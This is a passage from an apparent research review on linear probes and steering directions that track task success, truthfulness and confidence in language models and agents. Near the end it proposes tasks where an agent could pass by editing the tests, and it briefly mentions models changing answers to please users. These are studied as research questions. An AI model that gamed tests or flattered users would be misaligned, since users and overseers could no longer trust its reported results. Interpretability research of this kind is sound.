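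Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use largely independent directions for different kinds of correctness, but their transfer results suggest that science and biology share more than the low cosine between their directions implies. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, that cosine was below 0.16. Yet choosing biology answers with the science direction raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points over choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, while the biology direction brought no improvement. MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 questions per subject for estimating a direction, so the biology direction was probably a poor estimate.

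TruthfulQA's direction looks more distinct. In the three smallest models, the science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45. Many of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are things people commonly say, so a direction that partly detects how plausible an answer sounds would help with science questions but could easily mislead on TruthfulQA.

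### A small set of "value neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, find that probes from different tasks rely on the same positions in the activation. They call these positions "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to how good a situation is. There would be little reason to expect this overlap if each task had its own representation of success.

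They began with a small two-layer network that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the activation at each token. The training method, temporal-difference learning, penalises the squared difference between successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the prediction after token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a constant just below 1. At the end, the penalty compares the last prediction with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The network therefore learns to make predictions that change little from token to token and finish close to the outcome.

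Xu and colleagues found the value neurons by adding up the absolute weights from each position to the network's first layer and dropping the positions with the smallest totals. In layers 2 to 4 of Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning, they could drop 99% of the positions with little loss of AUROC. This held for maths, science, coding and instruction-following datasets, though they trained a new network for each dataset.

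#### Overlap and transfer

They measured overlap by dividing the number of positions that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Sets from GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC overlapped more than expected by chance, especially among the most heavily weighted positions. They also compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning. With 1% of positions selected, the overlap was 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.005 expected by chance, so each pair of models shared roughly 40% of their selected positions. Because these models are related, the result doesn't show that unrelated models would share any.

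Shared positions don't guarantee a shared direction either. The probes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ use the same two positions, but they are perpendicular.

Applying a trained network to new data is a better test. Xu and colleagues trained a network on MATH500 to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly, then applied it to GSM8K at the end of each question, before the model answered. Its AUROC was 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length alone and 0.640 for the model's stated confidence. They don't report the AUROC of a network trained on GSM8K, so the transfer gap is unknown. Both datasets are maths, and a prediction made before the model answers can only reflect difficulty.

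#### Zeroing the neurons

A causal test set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. This reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four early layers. Zeroing the same number of random positions left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing positions selected in the same way, but by a network trained to predict the next token, left it at 76.4%.

The damage was mostly limited to reasoning tasks. The next table gives the results for layer 2 of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo.

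| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Maths | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Maths | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model clearly needs these positions to reason, but that doesn't show that they represent its chance of success. Zeroing positions used for arithmetic would also hurt maths without hurting factual recall. Long solutions also give small disturbances more chances to cause an error than short factual answers do. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and note that the selected positions may change with the training samples and may overlap with positions that hold unusually large values.

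### How one signal can produce different directions

Suppose the activations in two tasks, A and B, each consist of two numbers. Let $s$ be the success signal, 1 for successful runs and −1 for failed ones, and let $n$ be a nuisance, a quantity that varies between runs but is unrelated to success, such as the length of the last tool output. In task A, the activation is $(s, n)$. In task B, the nuisance is also added to the first number, so the activation is $(s + n, n)$.

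The ideal probe for A is $(1, 0)$, which gives $s$. The ideal probe for B is $(1, -1)$, which gives $(s + n) - n = s$. Both recover the same signal, but their cosine similarity is only $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, because the second weight in B's probe serves to cancel the nuisance $n$ rather than to detect success.

More nuisances lower the cosine further. If $k$ of them leak into the first number in B, the ideal probe has a weight of 1 followed by $k$ weights of −1, and its cosine with A's probe is $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. That is 0.5 for three nuisances and 0.16 for 38. If each task has five nuisances of its own, the cosine is $1/6$, or about 0.17. An activation with thousands of numbers can contain many more nuisances than this.

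The cosine also doesn't determine how well the probes transfer. A's probe scores each run in B as $s$ plus the sum of the nuisances. With 38 independent, normally distributed nuisances, the AUROC is 0.59 if each has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.99 if each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The cosine is 0.16 in both cases.

This weakens the conclusion from the test in which Azizian and colleagues tried to match one probe by combining six others. Even if all seven datasets shared one success signal, the six probes might lack the weights needed to cancel the nuisances in the seventh dataset. The test shows that the best probe for that dataset lies outside the span of the other six, but the success signal itself might still lie within it.

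#### Noise in the probes

Probes trained on the same task can also have a low cosine similarity, because they learn from limited data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes to detect toxic text, each on a different sample of 500 examples from the same dataset. Their average cosine was 0.25. If probes for the same task can have a cosine that low, a cosine of 0.25 between probes for different tasks is not evidence that the tasks have different directions.

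Researchers can correct for this by also measuring agreement within each task. If $r_A$ is the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of task A, and $r_B$ is the same for B, the cosine without sampling noise is approximately

$$\cos\theta_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos\theta_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

If both probe directions have a reliability of 0.25 ($r_A = r_B = 0.25$), correcting for it raises a measured cosine of 0.16 to 0.64. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applied a reliability correction when it compared how different models arrange their truth directions for various categories of fact. The arrangements were similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with a corrected average of 0.798.

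Noise probably explains at least part of the low cosines that Armstrong and colleagues found. From the signal-to-noise ratios they report, two science directions estimated from separate sets of 50 questions would have a cosine of at most about 0.35 to 0.7, depending on the model. If the TruthfulQA directions are about as reliable, a measured cosine of 0.1 would correspond to at least 0.14 to 0.29 without the noise, again depending on the model. (The cancelling of nuisances can't explain these low cosines, because a difference between averages contains no weights added for that purpose.)

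High cosines need care as well, since the single failure axis reported within ALFWorld might only reflect task difficulty.

### Analyses that could reveal a shared signal

#### Comparing what changes with success

The simplest alternative to comparing the probes' weights is to compare the difference between the average activations of successes and failures across tasks. In the two-number example, $n$ averages zero in both groups, so this difference is $(2, 0)$ in both tasks and the cosine is 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses averages because its probe weights did not point along the difference between the classes.

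Directions computed from averages have a different weakness, because they include everything that accompanies success. If successful runs are shorter than failed ones in coding but longer in shopping, the two directions will contain opposite length components even if the success signal is the same.

#### Weighting by how much the activations vary

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tackle the problem in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) by weighting the cosine with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction:

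$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so directions along which the activations vary little have little effect on it. In the example with a single nuisance, the ordinary cosine is 0.71 however much the nuisance varies. The weighted cosine on B's data is above 0.99 if the nuisance has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.32 if it has a standard deviation of 3.

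Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and to detect several forms of lying. None of these probes was trained to predict task success. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC, and the ordinary cosine 56%. The 98% is partly expected because each probe was nearly perfect on its own data, so a transferred probe must do well if its scores closely match those of the probe trained on the target data. The weighted cosine describes transfer accurately, but it doesn't show whether two probes agree because both detect truth or because both detect some other cue.

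#### Training on several tasks at once

Probes trained on the five truth types transferred well between those types, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on single domains fail to find it.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that predict whether answers to factual questions are correct. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on others. Training jointly on several datasets raised the AUROCs to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

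However, a joint probe can succeed even when the tasks share no signal. In the earlier example, success lay along $(1, 0)$ in a crafting game and along $(0, 1)$ in a shop. The probe $(1, 1)$ works perfectly in both because it adds the two unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction might be such a sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while pushing them along the general direction made it favour them less.

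Leaving the target task out of the training mixture is a stricter test, because the probe can't learn signals specific to that task. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed this test.

#### Looking for weak but consistent transfer

If two tasks had nothing in common, a probe transferred between them would be about as likely to have an AUROC below 0.5 as above it. Weak but nearly always positive transfer therefore suggests that the tasks share something. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* tested this on 25 reasoning tasks. An activation from the model's written reasoning is copied into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer, and the probes predict whether this makes the model answer correctly. For both models, the AUROC was above 0.5 in 587 of the 600 possible transfers.

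Between tasks of different types, such as logic and language, the average was 0.65 for one model and 0.62 for the other, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for probes tested on the tasks they were trained on. If noise were equal in every dimension, these figures would correspond to a cosine of nearly 0.4 between probe directions. The tasks might share only a fairly trivial signal. Activations near the end of the reasoning are probably more likely to contain the answer, so the probes could be detecting how far the model has got in its reasoning.

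#### Erasing the signal from one task

Erasure is a more direct test of whether two tasks depend on the same part of the activations. The researcher finds the directions that predict success in task A, removes them from the activations for task B, and trains a new probe on what remains. In the two-number example, removing A's direction, $(1, 0)$, from B's activations leaves only the nuisance, $(0, n)$. The new probe drops to 0.5, which shows that $s$ was the success signal in both tasks. The result is the same with 38 nuisances, despite the cosine of 0.16. If B had a separate success signal, its new probe would still predict success.

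*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing a probe's direction doesn't remove the information the probe used, because other directions may carry it too. Researchers therefore have to train a new probe after the removal to check whether the information is still there. To remove it, they have to delete a whole subspace, for instance by training a probe, deleting its direction and repeating until no new probe does better than chance.

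Ying and colleagues erased the subspace for each of the five truth types in turn. Probes for the other types remained almost perfect on their own data, so none depended on the erased subspace. But they no longer transferred to the erased type and transferred to only some of the others. The researchers conclude that the types share some directions but not others.

The same test would work on agent runs already recorded, such as those from TextCraft and WebShop. It would have to measure the loss as a drop in within-task AUROC, because otherwise a shared signal of task difficulty could be mistaken for a shared run-level signal.

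## What transfer and its failure show about shared representations

Suppose researchers train a success probe on code repairs, apply it unchanged to WebShop, and get a pooled AUROC of 0.70. The model may represent success the same way in both environments, but the probe could also get that score by detecting how hard each request is, how confident the model is, or simple features of the text such as error messages.

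### Four explanations for a score of 0.70

If the model keeps a general record of how its run is going, the probe should rank successful attempts at a request above failed attempts at the same request. Its score should also drop when the agent makes a mistake, such as picking the wrong colour, and recover when the agent goes back to correct it. Researchers could test this by inserting one mistake into a run that was going well and recomputing the activations. Early agent probes have done little better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same task.

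A shared difficulty signal would leave the within-task AUROC at 0.5 and should be available before the agent acts. Researchers could check this by training a second coding probe on activations at the end of the instructions, then testing it on WebShop without retraining. If it scored 0.69 there, the agent's first few steps would have added almost nothing to the probe's transfer performance.

General confidence is harder to rule out as the reason a probe transfers, because it can vary between attempts at the same task. A model may represent how sure it is of what it is about to write, whatever the subject. But it can be confident and wrong, so the most useful test compares runs in which the agent was equally confident but had different outcomes. If the probe can't rank the successful runs above the failed ones, it is probably detecting confidence.

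Confidence and difficulty can be measured separately. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o each multiple-choice question 20 times with the options in different orders, and used its average accuracy to measure difficulty. They took its confidence from a single ordering. When they later allowed the model to decline to answer, confidence predicted whether it would decline with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of difficulty.

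Surface cues, such as error messages or run length, are the least interesting explanation and the easiest to test. If they explain the 0.70, a text classifier trained on the coding runs should transfer about as well as the probe. Researchers could also delete the error messages, or pad short runs with harmless steps, and see whether the probe ranks the runs differently.

For a fair comparison with a probe, a text classifier has to see everything the model saw. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used the first step of maths solutions to predict whether the solutions would be correct. A probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given only the words of that step had 0.59. They conclude that the model internally detects errors that its text doesn't reveal. But the activation also carries information about the question, which the classifier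 never saw, so some of the difference could come from how hard the question is. The probe's confidence interval also extends down to 0.63.

### Five explanations for a score of 0.52

A score near chance is just as ambiguous. The table gives a way to test each explanation.

| Explanation | What else it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate representations | A probe trained on WebShop works well, even without the directions that predict success in coding | Erase those directions from the WebShop activations and train a new probe |
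| A shared signal masked by nuisance features | A probe trained on WebShop works well, but gets much worse after the same erasure | The same erasure, and training on several other environments at once |
| Wrong layer or token | Coding probes from other layers or tokens transfer better | Choose the layer and token using a third environment |
| Mismatched labels | The probe predicts part of the outcome, such as buying the right type of product | Score the probe against each part separately |
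| Too little data | The confidence interval is wide, or the coding probe is still improving as researchers add tasks | Collect more runs in both environments |

The sample size is worth checking first. With 50 successful and 50 failed runs, all independent, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06. A score of 0.52 is then compatible with a true AUROC from about 0.41 to 0.63, a range that includes useful transfer. With 500 of each, the range narrows to 0.48 to 0.56.

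The best token for a probe to use can differ between subjects even when the prompts have a similar format. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes for problem difficulty on up to 60 models. For programming problems, the best probe always used one of the last five tokens of the prompt, and half the time the last one. For maths problems, the best position was sometimes up to 16 tokens from the end.

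An AUROC of 0.25 would be more informative than 0.52 because it would suggest that the signal is reversed rather than missing. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks for such reversals in robot-control models. It takes probe directions from individual positions inside the model and counts how often higher scores go with success and how often they go with failure on various benchmarks.

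### A signal can be readable but unused

Even a well-controlled transfer result wouldn't show that the model uses the signal the probe reads. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers $(s, a)$, where $s$ tracks how well the run is going, but later layers choose the next action using only $a$. The probe $(1, 0)$ predicts success perfectly, but changing $s$ doesn't affect what the agent does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes this point about readable representations in general, and argues that combining probing with an intervention is a stronger test than either alone.

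Researchers can intervene by adding a direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering, or by removing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Steering often fails to improve a model's answers. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights and the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers, and none consistently helped on new questions. But a failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, steering didn't correct the model's errors, yet erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points.

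Steering may also fail even if the model uses its estimate of success, because raising the estimate doesn't supply a missing fact or fix a bug. It should make an agent overconfident, so it submits its work sooner and checks it less. A better experiment would therefore measure choices that ought to depend on the estimate, such as whether to stop, run another test or go back a page.

Kumaran and colleagues measured a choice of this kind by giving Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and the option to decline. Their confidence direction was the difference in average activation between 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction didn't just separate right answers from wrong ones.

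On 500 other questions, the model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when its activations were pushed strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they were pushed strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as we would expect if it had become more willing to guess.

This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the model answers, but the effect may be fairly direct, because Kumaran and colleagues defined the direction by the model's preference for answering over declining. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to probability shifting from declining to the real answers. That figure doesn't settle how direct the effect is, because the model picks the most probable option, so a large enough shift is itself a change of choice.

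### Steering towards correct answers

#### Code correctness

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for directions linked to correct code in the activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a list of thousands. They used short Python problems to select some directions for predicting whether a program would pass its tests and others for steering the model.

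The error predictor's AUROC was only about 0.6. Its F1 of 0.821 was slightly below the 0.824 it would get by always predicting failure, since the model fails about 70% of the problems.

Steering with a different direction, which was active more often on problems the model solved, fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones. The model's pass rate without steering was 29.9%, so steering it on every problem would lower that rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

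Removing the steering direction did much more damage. It broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. The model often wrote only comments, or nothing at all, so it may need this direction to write code in the first place. That is different from representing whether the code is right. (The damage to maths from zeroing "value neurons" is ambiguous in the same way.)

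#### Eight attention heads

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, achieved much larger improvements in maths. They told models to answer without showing any working, and studied the attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. For each head, they computed a direction, the difference between its average output before right answers and before wrong ones. Most heads contained some information about correctness, but the researchers steered only the eight whose directions most favoured the first words of correct answers.

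Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 88.0% for Gemma4-12B. Reversing the steering direction reduced Llama's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 65.0% without steering in the same test. Choosing heads by how well they predict correctness could also lower accuracy. On MATH-500, it cut Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%.

The steered models seem to have improved because they started writing out their working. Gemma's average answer to a GSM8K problem grew from 67 tokens to 140. Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and the method favours heads that make such openings more likely. So the direction probably controls something that causes success, rather than the model's estimate of its chance of succeeding.

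This would also explain why the intervention transferred to other maths problems. Llama's accuracy on a set of modified GSM8K problems rose from 60.4% to 71.1% with the settings from GSM8K. Its accuracy on harder competition problems rose only from 21.5% to 22.7% with the settings from MATH.

Lugoloobi and Russell saw something similar when they steered a small maths model along a difficulty direction. Steering towards "easy" raised the model's accuracy, apparently because it wrote more code and was less likely to repeat one word until it ran out of space.

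#### Hidden error awareness

Yuan and colleagues tried four interventions with their maths probe and concluded that the signal was "diagnostic, not causal". Two of the four don't test that claim. In one, the probe chose the best of 12 solutions to each problem, which doesn't change the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chosen solutions were right 62% of the time, against 56% for a random choice, though at least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems. This probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.95, so most of its accuracy probably came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the chosen solutions were right 70% of the time, against 72% for a random choice.

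In another test, the model was asked to revise answers that the probe had flagged. Even when all the incorrect answers and no others were flagged, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so the main problem was that the model couldn't fix its mistakes.

The remaining two do change the activations. Removing the probe direction barely changed accuracy (from 53% to 55% for the smaller model and from 60% to 61% for the larger), which suggests that neither model relied on it much. Yuan and colleagues also mixed activations from a right solution into a wrong one, and an equal mixture reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. But mixing changes the whole activation, including whatever tracks progress through the solution, so it doesn't test the error signal specifically. The reported percentages are also consistent with sets of only 23 problems for the smaller model and 15 for the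 larger.

#### Overthinking and overacting in coding agents

In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant interventions on agents. They labelled the steps of coding runs as "overthinking" (continuing to reason about information the agent already has), "overacting" (issuing commands without taking in the results), or neither. Two directions in the activations distinguished these steps with an AUROC of about 0.9. Pulling activations back whenever they moved too far along either direction raised the share of tasks solved by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 for Gemma-4-26B, averaged across two coding benchmarks and one for general agents.

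*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description. The better of two versions raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 55.0% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 28.1% to 32.6% on Terminal-Bench, a gain of four out of 89 command-line tasks. The SWE-bench scores are all whole percentages, which suggests the test used 100 tasks rather than the full 500, so the gain there may be only seven tasks. The comparison doesn't include limiting activations along random directions, which might also help.

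These directions describe how the agent is working, not whether it will succeed. For example, an agent can overthink and still fix the bug. The results show that researchers can help an agent succeed by changing its habits through its activations. A change in habits could also plausibly explain the small gain when Kaur and colleagues steered agents using their success labels.

### From a shared signal to a general goal

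Someone who wanted to infer a general goal from a transferred probe would need to establish roughly four claims:

1. The model has one signal for how its run is going, and the signal works in very different environments.
2. The signal affects which actions the model chooses.
3. The model chooses actions because it expects them to lead to success, as the signal measures it.
4. It will continue to do this in environments where it has never trained.

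Well-controlled transfer tests could support the claim that the signal is shared, and steering could show that it affects actions, but neither would show that the agent is aiming at success. An agent that estimates a 10% chance of success might use that estimate to decide when to stop and tell the user it is stuck, without trying to raise the estimate. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, greater confidence made the model more likely to answer, but the results give no evidence that the model was trying to become more confident.

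To test whether an agent aims at success, researchers could pause a run where the agent has two reasonable options, try both, and record the signal after each. Such an agent should usually prefer the option that leads to the higher signal. The evidence would be stronger if artificially raising the signal after one option, while the agent simulates what would follow, also made the agent more likely to choose that option. This second test only works on agents that compare simulated outcomes before acting, and not all do.

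The kind of success the signal tracks also matters. In most coding benchmarks, a correct fix and a passing test suite go together, so a probe can't distinguish them. Researchers could build tasks in which the agent can pass by editing the tests. If the signal rises when the agent does this, the model may be tracking its expected reward, whereas if the signal stays low, the model may be tracking whether it has done what the user asked. These are quite different goals, but either could be shared across environments.

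#### A signal from pretraining

Transfer could also come mostly from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text written by people, including bug reports, worked solutions and forum threads in which someone tries one fix after another. People write different things after a success than after a failure, so representing whether an attempt is going well helps the model predict the text that follows. A model could therefore learn a general success signal before it ever acts in an environment.

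Some evidence suggests that related signals already appear in base models, before any instruction training. Lugoloobi and Russell found that human ratings of maths difficulty were about as easy to predict from base models as from later versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.860 in the base model and 0.864 in the instruction-tuned one. Tahimic and Cheng found their directions in a base model, and the steering direction still fixed 2.93% of failing programs after instruction training. Neither study tested whether a model tracks the progress of an agent run, but both show that reinforcement learning isn't the only possible source of a signal that transfers.

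#### General goals without a success signal

A failed transfer test wouldn't rule out a general goal either. Suppose an agent always identifies which part of the user's request remains undone and then works on that part. It could pursue this goal in a code repository, a shop or a simulated kitchen without ever estimating its chance of success. A success probe trained in one environment might then fail in the others, because there would be no such estimate for it to detect.

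The model might also estimate success in a way that a linear probe can't detect, even if it uses that estimate in every environment. For example, it might combine several activations only at the moment of a decision.

Arghal and colleagues point out that behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's goal, since an agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with a different goal may behave well when this serves its purposes. They therefore also probe for the agent's beliefs and plans, including its beliefs about its own location and the goal's location, and the actions it will take next. These probes are useful additions to a success probe for inferring a goal, because a plan shows what the agent is heading towards, whereas an estimate of success shows only how likely the agent believes it is to get there.

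#### When a shared signal would be strong evidence

A shared signal can still be useful evidence of a shared representation. Suppose a direction found in coding runs also predicted which attempts at the same shopping request would succeed. Suppose too that lowering activation along that direction made a shopping agent compare more products, a coding agent rerun its tests and a household agent search another room, while raising it made all three finish sooner. There would be no obvious reason to expect these effects if the agent used a separate routine for each environment, because each routine could rely on its own local cues.

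General confidence could also produce these effects, so researchers would need to test runs in which the agent was confidently wrong. But a result like this would make general goal pursuit a noticeably more likely explanation, especially if the agent also chose whichever unfamiliar option would raise the signal. It would be much stronger evidence than a pooled AUROC of 0.70.

### Comparing a model before and after training

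The most informative experiment would compare three versions of one model: before reinforcement learning, after training on coding alone, and after the same amount of training spread over coding, household and tool-use tasks. None of the training would include WebShop. For each version, researchers would train a probe on coding runs and measure its within-task AUROC on WebShop.

The table shows four invented patterns of results and what each would suggest.

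| Before training | After coding only | After several environments | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | The shared signal came from pretraining |
| 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.67 | Reinforcement learning strengthens a shared signal, even in one environment |
| 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.67 | Training in several environments produces a shared signal |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | The probe finds no shared signal, for any of the reasons already given for a score of 0.52 |

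Training also changes how often the model succeeds and which mistakes it makes, and this could shift these scores even if its representations stayed the same. Researchers could limit this problem by feeding the same recorded runs through all three versions, so that only the activations differ. They would also need to train a probe on WebShop for each version, to show whether success had simply become easier to detect there.

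Running each of the three versions eight times on 200 tasks in each of four environments would produce 19,200 runs, slightly fewer than Silva and colleagues collected for their coding study. The reinforcement learning would require additional compute.

The closest existing work studied probes for problem difficulty rather than task success. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which raised its MATH500 accuracy from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, and fitted new probes at every training step. Probes for human difficulty ratings stayed about as accurate or improved. Probes for ratings based on how often other language models solved the problems got worse, losing up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers.

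So reinforcement learning doesn't strengthen every signal related to success. The decline is hard to interpret, though, because the ratings came from other models and this model's own strengths changed during training. Lugoloobi and Russell followed one training run on one subject and didn't test whether a probe for one kind of difficulty worked on the other.

The three-version experiment should include steering too. Researchers could push a shopping agent's activations along the coding direction and measure how often it buys straight away instead of looking further. If steering changed the agent's choices only in the version trained in several environments, it would suggest the training had connected a general success signal to behaviour. If steering worked equally well before training, the connection would already have been there.
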